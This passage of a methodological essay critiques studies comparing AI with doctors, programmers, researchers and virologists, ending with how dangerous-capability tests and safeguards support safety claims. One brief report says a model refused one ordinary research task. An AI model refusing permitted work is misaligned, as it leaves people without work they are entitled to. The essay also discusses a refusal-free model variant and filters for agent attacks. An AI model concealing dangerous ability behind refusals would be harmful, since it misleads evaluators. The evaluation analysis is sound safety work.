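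The highest possible ratio of AI accuracy to doctors' accuracy also falls as doctors improve. A perfect AI would be 5.0 times as accurate as doctors who score 19.9%, but only 2.1 times as accurate as doctors who score 46.8%. Some fall in the ratio was therefore inevitable, and the gap in percentage points is a better measure. That gap also shrinks, but 33.5 points on 325 patients is far more than chance would produce.

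The emergency result is the strongest evidence for Microsoft's claim, because it removes the objection that the AI is good only at journal puzzles. But the test still lacked healthy patients, because it used records of people admitted to hospital and left out the many emergency patients whom doctors examine and send home. The records also came from only one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, through the research database MIMIC-IV-ED. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the panel of simulated doctors added little on emergency cases, which suggests that the underlying models again accounted for most of the accuracy.

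Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess are preparing to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' recommendations for real patients at the hospital. If they include people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, the study could provide the false positive rate that both earlier versions lacked.

### Six experiments, one with emergency patients

The April study had already used patients from the same hospital. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments:

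| Task | Cases | OpenAI model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published journal puzzles | 143 | Right diagnosis listed in 78.3% | Lower, on the 101 cases with a human baseline |
| Writing up the reasoning behind a diagnosis | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | Perfect score on 28 of 80 for senior physicians |
| Deciding how to manage a patient | 5 | Median score 89% | 34% with ordinary resources, 41% with GPT-4 |
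| Diagnosing unpublished written cases | 6 | Median score 97% | 74% with ordinary resources, 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | About as accurate as GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |
| Giving second opinions on emergency patients | 76 | 67.1% right at triage | 55.3% and 50.0% |

The paper's abstract mentions a baseline of "hundreds of physicians", but most of them took part in the probability task, which had five cases. The emergency comparison that made the headlines involved two physicians.

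Most of the human results in the other five experiments came from earlier studies. In four of the five, new graders scored the model's answers, and the researchers compared those scores with the old ones. The new graders therefore knew they were marking an AI, and might have been more generous or stricter than the earlier graders. The six unpublished cases are the ones Goh and colleagues had given to 50 physicians. On these, the model scored an estimated 20.2 points higher than physicians with ordinary resources, but the interval ran from 0.4 points lower to 40.9 points higher, so the difference was not quite statistically significant.

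The check for memorised answers was also weak. The model found the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the journal puzzles published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards. These percentages are consistent with 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones, which would give the 6.3-point difference a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The emergency records were private, so memorisation isn't a problem there.

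The emergency experiment was much better designed. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues drew patients at random from a two-week period (*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2024 preprint). The model and two physicians worked from the same notes at three stages: triage, the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis, then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A separate language model had put all the lists into one format, and when asked to guess the source, the graders answered "can't tell" 84% and 94% of the time. The team also took the cautious approach of counting unanswered cases as errors for both the model and the physicians.

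In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation "exemplary". That is a fair description of the blinding, but the graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing them. This disagreement makes the results less precise but doesn't obviously favor either side.

The triage notes included a presumptive diagnosis, and by the last stage the notes included the admitting team's assessment and plan. The model's score of 81.6% at admission therefore partly reflected what the hospital's doctors already thought. The two physicians had the same help, so the comparison is fair, but the scores don't measure how well the model or the physicians would do without a medical team's work to build on.

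### Nine patients out of 76

At triage, the model's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 of the 76 patients. Physician 1 managed this for 42 and Physician 2 for 38. The model led Physician 1 by nine patients, or 11.8 percentage points.

If the model and the physician had seen two separate groups of 76 patients, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.671 × 0.329/76 + 0.553 × 0.447/76) = 0.078

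Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 15 points. The interval would run from about 4 points in the physician's favour to 27 in the model's, so chance could explain the gap. The model's lead over Physician 2 was 17.1 points, and the same method would give an interval of about 2 to 33.

But both saw the same patients, so this calculation uses the wrong formula. Patients whom both diagnosed, or neither did, tell us nothing about who is better. The margin depends on how often only one of them was right, and different counts can produce the same 51 and 42:

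| Only the model right | Only Physician 1 right | Both right | Neither right | Gap and approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 42 | 25 | 11.8 points (5 to 19) |
| 20 | 11 | 31 | 14 | 11.8 points (−2 to 26) |
| 34 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 11.8 points (−8 to 31) |

In the first row, the model correctly diagnoses every patient the physician does and nine more, which would be strong evidence that it is better. In the last row, the two have very different strengths, and using both would find the diagnosis for every patient. The real counts are probably closer to the first row than the last, since some patients are hard for everybody, but the published percentages aren't enough to determine them. Brodeur and colleagues did give case-by-case counts when they compared two models on 70 journal cases. The newer model did better on 17, the older one did better on 5, and they tied on 48.

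The team's own analysis used a regression designed for repeated measurements and found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. I would trust this more than the unpaired calculation, but it can't make up for having only two physicians. The two differed by five points. With a sample of two, the formal margin of error on the average for all internists would be more than 30 points, so the result applies only to these two people.

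### Dangerous diagnoses first

Both physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Kristen Panthagani, who is training as an emergency physician, makes this her first criticism in You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*. She points out that headlines saying AI had beaten emergency doctors were false, because the researchers never tested any. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

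Panthagani's biggest frustration is that the coverage misunderstood what emergency doctors do, which raises a problem with the target condition. Emergency doctors first try to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them, so they list dangerous diseases before common ones. For a patient with chest pain, a doctor might list a heart attack, a torn aorta, a clot in the lung, a collapsed lung and a ruptured oesophagus. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, that list scores zero in this study, even though the doctor did the job properly. Panthagani would rather know how often the AI misses deadly conditions.

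This is a strong objection to any claim about triage, but it explains the 11.8-point difference less well. The hospital had admitted all 76 patients, so few of them can have had heartburn, and the internists may not have filled their lists with dangerous diseases as an emergency doctor would. Panthagani also says that the model's advantage disappeared at admission, a stage internists know well. This is only partly right, because Physician 1 had nearly caught up by then but Physician 2 was still 12 points behind. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the model and the physicians were equal.

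Much of the argument appears in the paper's own list of limitations, which describes the emergency experiment as a proof of concept. The list also notes that emergency decisions are often about triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis. Peter Brodeur went further in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, warning that a model can name the right disease and still recommend unnecessary tests that harm the patient. Neither the list nor Brodeur's warning covers how often the model missed a deadly condition in the 76 patients.

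One of the other experiments did look at dangerous diagnoses, using 18 of the teaching cases for which the researchers had a list of diseases that a doctor must not miss. From the triage information, the model included a median of 92% of these diseases, which was not significantly better than the senior physicians, the trainees or GPT-4. The study therefore has no evidence that the AI is ahead on the measure that matters most to an emergency doctor, though the sample is small and could have missed a real advantage or disadvantage.

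Some of the publicity looks too strong. Arjun Manrai, a senior member of the team, told Fortune (2026) that the model "eclipsed both prior models and our physician baselines" on virtually every benchmark. But the model did not significantly beat the physicians on dangerous diagnoses or on the six unpublished cases. The published paper is more cautiously worded than the preprint and no longer calls the model's performance superhuman.

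### Are the published figures already out of date?

Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, well over a year before the April paper appeared. The figures may understate the accuracy of current systems, since newer models did better than older ones in both studies. On the 70 journal cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. On Microsoft's benchmark, o3 scored 29 points more than GPT-4o.

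However, newer models don't always score higher. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-4 on the six unpublished cases. Microsoft's 83.2% from 2026 is slightly below the 85.5% that the best version reached in the preprint, although the later paper included newer models. The preprint and the later paper may have used different settings, or mistakes in the reference diagnoses and the grading may prevent better models from scoring much higher. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the older journal cases, which could raise their scores.

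A current model would probably match or beat the published scores on similar written cases. But better scores would not show how emergency doctors would have done or how many healthy people the model would alarm, and those gaps matter most for a hospital. The newer model might raise more or fewer false alarms than o1, but nobody measured the rate for either.

### What each study supports

The narrowest claim from Microsoft's work is that MAI-DxO, running on o3, solved difficult journal cases in a text simulation far more often than 21 generalists who could not look anything up. The widest claim I think the evidence supports is that systems built on strong language models find the recorded diagnosis more often than individual generalists when working step by step through the written records of patients ill enough for hospital. This seems to hold for both emergency admissions and rare diseases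 and, at least on the journal cases, when the doctors can consult references. The claim does not extend to specialists, teams of doctors or patients who may have nothing wrong with them.

Brodeur and colleagues found that o1 included the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 of 76 admitted patients at triage, while one internist did so for 42 and another for 38. The broadest claim this supports is that a language model from 2024 could read the notes of patients at a Boston hospital and suggest a list of diagnoses at least comparable to an internist's. That is enough to justify a trial of AI second opinions in emergency departments, but it is not evidence that AI is better than emergency doctors at emergency medicine.

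## Do claims about AI ability outside medicine have the same faults?

Developers also compare AI systems with programmers, researchers and office professionals. In these comparisons, the index test is the AI's code, experiments or report, and the reference standard may be a set of automated tests, a score on hidden data or an expert's opinion. The faults found in medical studies recur here, and some of them again make the AI look worse than it is.

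### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. Each is a bug report or request that a human programmer has already dealt with. An AI model reads the description and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes every automated test for that problem. The model doesn't see the tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection to remove faulty ones.

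Many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. The most common fault was overly strict tests. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

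The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If the other 418 are sound and a model solves 350 of them but none of the faulty ones, it scores 70%, although it has solved 84% of the sound problems.

OpenAI's other finding suggests that scores may instead be too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that the project had introduced in a later release. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or of the human programmer's fix. This shows that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. The 31 suspicious successes account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best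 published score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

The audit has the weakness of discrepant analysis, because the engineers looked only at problems where the model had tended to fail. They could find tests that were too strict, but were unlikely to find tests so lax that a wrong solution passed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, was broader. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and engineers judged 249 of them broken. By their count, at most 482 tasks were sound. The best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those successes came on broken tasks. Lax tests probably explain many of them. The model may also have guessed unstated requirements or seen the code before, or the engineers may have wrongly judged some tasks broken. OpenAI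 withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

Neither benchmark compares AI with programmers directly. The tests came with the human fix, so the programmer who wrote that fix would automatically score close to 100%, just as a treating doctor does when the discharge diagnosis is the reference standard.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The tests also measure only part of what makes code useful. In open-source projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the software. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. By this estimate, a model that scores 60% would have written code that maintainers would accept as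 it stood for only about 30% of the tasks.

The AI agents in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and they had only one attempt. A human programmer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, so the result can't be compared with the share of human changes that maintainers eventually merge. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, run by the coding company Cognition, that makes the maintainer's decision the target condition. In version 1.1, graders used hidden tests and a scoring guide written by maintainers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the guide as covering correct behaviour, style and the project's own conventions. This is a better reference standard for useful code, but it depends partly on human taste, and maintainers of different projects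 may disagree about the same change.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the main set of hard tasks in version 1.1. According to a footnote, Astra ran with extra instructions to follow the project's conventions, ending with "The goal is clean, mergeable code." OpenAI lists no such instructions for the other models. The instructions may account for some of the 5.8-point gain, although OpenAI says it did not tune them for the test. Neither score can show whether AI is better or worse than programmers until programmers attempt the same tasks and the same graders mark their work.

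### The best of a few experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose experiments, has a stronger human comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and recruited 24 experts. The experts and the models worked under the same conditions. They described experiments in words, and the same separate AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

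The models were compared with the best expert attempt on each task. This is harder to beat than the average expert, but the total of 24 experts makes it seem harder than it was. At least two experts attempted each task, and the average was three if each expert did only one. If experts' scores on a task averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of three would average about 117 and the best of 24 about 139. Each model's result on a task was its average over six runs, so the models did not benefit from this kind of selection.

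| Model | Efficiency compared with the best experts (95% interval) | Final score compared with the best experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |

An efficiency of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time to reach the experts' score. Its final score, measured as improvement over a simple starting solution, was only 14% better than theirs. Both can be true because progress slows down, so a model that matches the experts' final result after 17 of its 40 hours may gain little in the other 23. The choice of measure matters even more for the trend. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores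 have doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn report both figures, but a headline writer can choose to report just one.

The efficiency figure is also indirect. Once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison can't show how far ahead it is, so the researchers compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human terms. The conversion rates between their reference points varied up to ninefold from task to task. The intervals include that uncertainty, but in the terms of a multi-reader study, they allow for a different sample of tasks but not of experts. With about three experts per task, another group might have set a noticeably different standard. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone changes its efficiency only slightly, to 2.25.

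Giving everyone the same coding agent stops people from winning by coding faster, but it also leaves out much of a researcher's work, including writing code, finding bugs and noticing from the code that an experiment doesn't test what it was meant to test. An automated monitor rejected about 5.6 of the experts' proposals per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time, so they were still learning to work this way. Rejected proposals used no computing time, which limits the harm to the experts' scores. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether separating proposals from coding handicapped Opus 4.8 and found that it did about as well when it wrote its own code, but the check didn't cover the experts.

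The researchers also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Eight percent of them modified a known method, and the rest combined or tuned existing ones.

### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take skilled people four hours, however long the model itself takes.

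A model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on the case mix. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes people twice as long, and its horizon on clearly specified tasks is four hours. It then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If vague instructions and missing information divide its odds by four, the same model has a horizon of one hour on tasks with those problems, and two hours on a test with equal numbers of both kinds.

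The horizon also depends on whose times METR uses. If programmers who didn't know the software took twice as long as its maintainers, using their times instead of the maintainers' would double the horizon. METR (2026) also warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices in its own analysis.

Jaffe and Sherburn rated their research tasks against METR's list of 16 features that make a task "messy". Their tasks averaged 7.5, against about 3.7 for the original tasks behind METR's horizon. They still consider their tasks cleaner than real research, because the researcher always gets a quick and reliable score. To see how much this mattered, they hid the score and the method of calculating it on four tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 of the experts', and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically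 significant. The lower figures are also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score available and nobody knows how much efficiency they would have lost without it.

The pattern is similar in office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions for a set of professional tasks to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the context. But again, professionals did not attempt the tasks with the shorter instructions. Vague instructions also make people's work worse, so a fair comparison would give the same instructions to both the professionals and the model.

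### Graders who can guess whose work it is

GDPval is OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals in 44 occupations, from accountants to film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, along with their finished product for each. Other members of the same occupation then compared that product with an AI's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's.

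Removing the labels did not fully hide the source. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised the AI might have scored its work lower or higher, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Brodeur and colleagues put every answer into a common format, but this is harder for slides and spreadsheets because the layout is part of the work.

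Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. In a simple model with no ties, where graders make mistakes independently, each grader would pick the better product about 82% of the time. An AI whose work was truly better on 80% of tasks would then appear to win only 69%. Grading mistakes like these move the result towards 50%, so they understate the lead of whichever side is ahead.

The usual summary, "wins or ties", can make an AI that is level with or behind professionals look ahead. If two equally good contenders tie in 20% of comparisons, each wins or ties 60%. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so this would be just under 2% of all its work. The reviewers did not rate the losing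 work of the professionals it was compared with, so we can't tell whether those professionals made such mistakes less often.

Later models did much better. Aigazine, a news site, reports that graders preferred GPT-5.2's work or called it a tie in 70.9% of cases, and AI Prompt Packs, a commercial site, reports 83% for GPT-5.4. Both sources are second-hand, but if the figures are right, ties and stylistic clues are unlikely to explain them on their own. OpenAI's results tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include GDPval.

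More recent rankings on these tasks compare AI models with one another, and no point on the scale represents a professional. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1,866, on a scale where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1,600. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared AI work with the professionals' work, but it used a language model as the judge. Three such judges agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of comparisons, about as often as human graders did. The judges were therefore consistent, but they may share a preference for work that resembles their own.

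### What is an author's verdict worth?

Research papers have no answer key, and blind peer review is an unreliable substitute. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another reference standard. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written those submissions to review the agents' papers.

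The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use each, plus computing power for experiments. They handled the engineering without human help, except with a bug in the software that ran them. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and wrote up negative results. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

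The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could spot a weak experiment that an ordinary reviewer might miss. The agents also couldn't have found the answers online. In other respects, these verdicts break most of the rules for a reference standard. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They already had their own answers, and may have marked down papers that took a different approach. They also co-wrote the study, and its core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The paper discloses this view.

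Some of the evidence doesn't depend on their opinion. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have meant automatic rejection. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions. So it is reasonable to believe these papers were poor.

It is much harder to know how often AI research would succeed in general, because no successes in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 84%. The reviewers also rejected everything they saw, so we can't tell whether they would have recognised a good AI paper. In diagnostic terms, their verdicts might have high specificity and unknown sensitivity. A fairer test would also give the questions to human researchers for six days, put all the papers into the same style, and have the original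 authors review them without knowing who wrote which.

Experts can disagree about what good research is. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, looking for pairs where researchers agreed on which proposal was better, but it estimates that researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Researchers can calculate sensitivity and specificity only for a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a patient has a blood clot. The quality of a report is a matter of degree. TasteVal produces a continuous score and GDPval a preference, so neither has a sensitivity or a specificity. Researchers could create a yes-or-no condition by setting a pass mark, but the result would depend on where they set it. Some tasks already have a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a piece of code contains a security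 flaw, and so do many tests of dangerous abilities. For these tasks the false positive rate matters as much as it does in screening.

Most work also has no natural prevalence. A hospital can enrol every patient with chest pain for three months, but researchers have no comparable queue of all the tasks in the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues came fairly close to a representative sample by choosing large sectors, then the occupations with the highest total wages, then tasks that cover most of each occupation's activities. They still had to leave out physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge. The mix of tasks also changes as AI improves, because people give it different work. Narrower claims are easier to test. For example, researchers could test whether an AI can maintain one piece of software by giving it every request that users submit over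 six months.

Another difference is that the amount of effort can vary. A blood test follows a fixed procedure, but an AI can make a hundred attempts, and a person can work for another week. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123. A comparison could reasonably equalize computing time, working hours or spending, and the choice might change the winner.

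Claims about mathematical proofs avoid most of these problems. If a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, how it is worded, or whether the AI had read related work. The best earlier result is already public and serves as the human baseline, so nobody has to recruit a panel of mathematicians. For example, mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a proof, produced with the model's help, that reduces it to 186.

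Readers still have to check that the formal statement says the same thing as the famous problem, just as they would check the target condition in a diagnostic study. They also can't tell from a proof how many other problems the AI failed to solve, or how much people helped. A proof can show that an AI, perhaps with help, did something no mathematician had done. Testing whether AI is better than mathematicians at solving problems in general would require a list of problems chosen in advance, with every failure reported.

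## What do these lessons mean for claims that an AI system is safe?

A developer can argue that an AI system is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards stop people from using that ability. Both arguments rely on tests that found nothing or almost nothing. In diagnostic terms, the dangerous ability or the harmful request is the target condition, and the developer wants to rule it out.

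When a company claims that its AI outperforms experts, readers should look for faults in the test that make the AI look too good, but when the claim is that the AI couldn't help someone cause mass harm, they should look for faults that make it look too weak. For example, a careless prompt can make the AI perform worse than it could. That understates its ability in a comparison with experts, and in a safety test it gives false reassurance.

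### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Missing a dangerous ability usually does more harm than a false alarm, which may lead only to unnecessary safeguards. A test used to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs high sensitivity, even if that means lower specificity. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a test with 95% specificity detects half of those 20. It clears 10 dangerous models and 76 harmless ones, so 12% of the cleared models are dangerous. With 95% sensitivity, it would clear only one dangerous model, and the share would fall to 1.3%. Even if its specificity then dropped to 60%, the share would be only 2%.

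Sensitivity depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. Testers have a 10% chance of seeing it succeed if they try once, 65% if they try 10 times, and 96% if they try 30 times. If a poor prompt cuts the success rate to 2%, 30 attempts will reveal the ability only 45% of the time.

Testers can also mistake a refusal for inability. SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for release refused one biosecurity task outright, but a variant without trained refusals set a new high score on it. Anyone who scored the refusal as a failure would have missed the model's ability to do the task.

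To measure sensitivity, testers need known positives, meaning cases that certainly have the target condition. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a small check of this kind, in which two filters each flagged all three obvious attacks. This result shows that each filter can flag attacks, but it is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%. For a test of ability, the known positives could be skilled people or a model trained to do the task. If these known positives also fail the test, a new model's failure is weak evidence that it is harmless.

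### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, led to a prominent claim that AI had overtaken experts in a hazardous field. It covers practical problems with virology experiments, where the same advice could help someone develop a vaccine or misuse a virus. SecureBio led the work and describes it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

The team recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with names hidden on both sides. The team then dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out material it considered too hazardous. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The correct answer to each was the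 consensus of a few virologists.

For the human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When o3 was compared with each virologist on that virologist's matched questions, it outscored 94% of them. This second comparison is fairer because both sides answered the same questions.

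The scoring rule makes the gap look large. To get credit for a question, a virologist or a model had to select all the correct statements from a list of 4 to 10 and none of the wrong ones. If every list had six statements and mistakes were independent, the virologists' 22.1% would mean judging about 78% of single statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% would mean about 87%. The model would still be ahead, but by about 9 percentage points instead of 22.

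The ban on consulting colleagues also held the virologists back. SecureBio describes asking several colleagues as a normal way to solve such problems, and a small group might have come much closer to the consensus than one person did. SecureBio suggests that the models did well because they had absorbed the field's consensus from their training data. It also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the answer key in some cases, and the key may be wrong in some of these. Most of these faults exaggerate the AI's lead over virologists working under normal conditions, so in a safety evaluation they would cause false alarms rather than misses.

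The experts' low score also shows that a low score doesn't rule out skill in virology. Virologists are known positives, meaning people already known to have that skill. If a developer treated any score below 40% as proof that a model couldn't help in a laboratory, the same rule would imply that the average virologist couldn't help either.

Developers used to get some reassurance when models did worse than experts on biology tests. METR (2026) points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests alone can no longer rule out the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the virology test and outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on a related test about human pathogens, compared with 31% for experts. It counts 279 questions in the full virology test instead of the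 original 322, and uses only those without images, so scores from different years and reports may not be comparable.

### Novices in the laboratory

A model that answers hard questions about experiments might still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

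The participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the steps of producing a virus, but didn't involve a dangerous virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

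The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers included every participant. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

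The trial does not show that AI gave no help. On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

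For a safety claim, the upper end of the interval matters most. A team trying to rule out dangerous assistance would need to set a tolerable limit in advance, as the MASAI researchers did, and then show that the upper end of the interval falls below it. The novice trial was designed to detect a benefit, not to exclude one. It is still good evidence against the large effect that experts and experienced forecasters had expected when they predicted a 27% success rate with AI.

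### Why test scores and real help can differ

AI helps novices greatly when the task is to answer the test questions. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, biology novices scored 5.1% on questions from the virology test with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts, and only ten people took the written tests. But novices had the same time limit with and without AI, and the fivefold difference between their scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

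In a written question, an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in technical terms. In a laboratory, novices have to do all of that themselves, judge whether the AI's reply makes sense and then carry it out by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they needed to watch somebody use the technique. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

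Medicine provides a close parallel. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of written scenarios. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group.

Wrong advice from the AI was another obstacle in the laboratory. The original trial recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task, but only 12 completed it. This made a lack of manual skill look like the main problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the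 manual stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

The trial also included only beginners. METR notes that testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new and dangerous designs would be substantially harder, and that developers released four leading models while the trial was running. So the trial is a useful check on the test scores, but it can't show that current models are safe.

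### No failures in 300 trials

If developers can't rule out a dangerous ability, they have to rely on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes this position. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and chemistry and describes measures to limit the risk.

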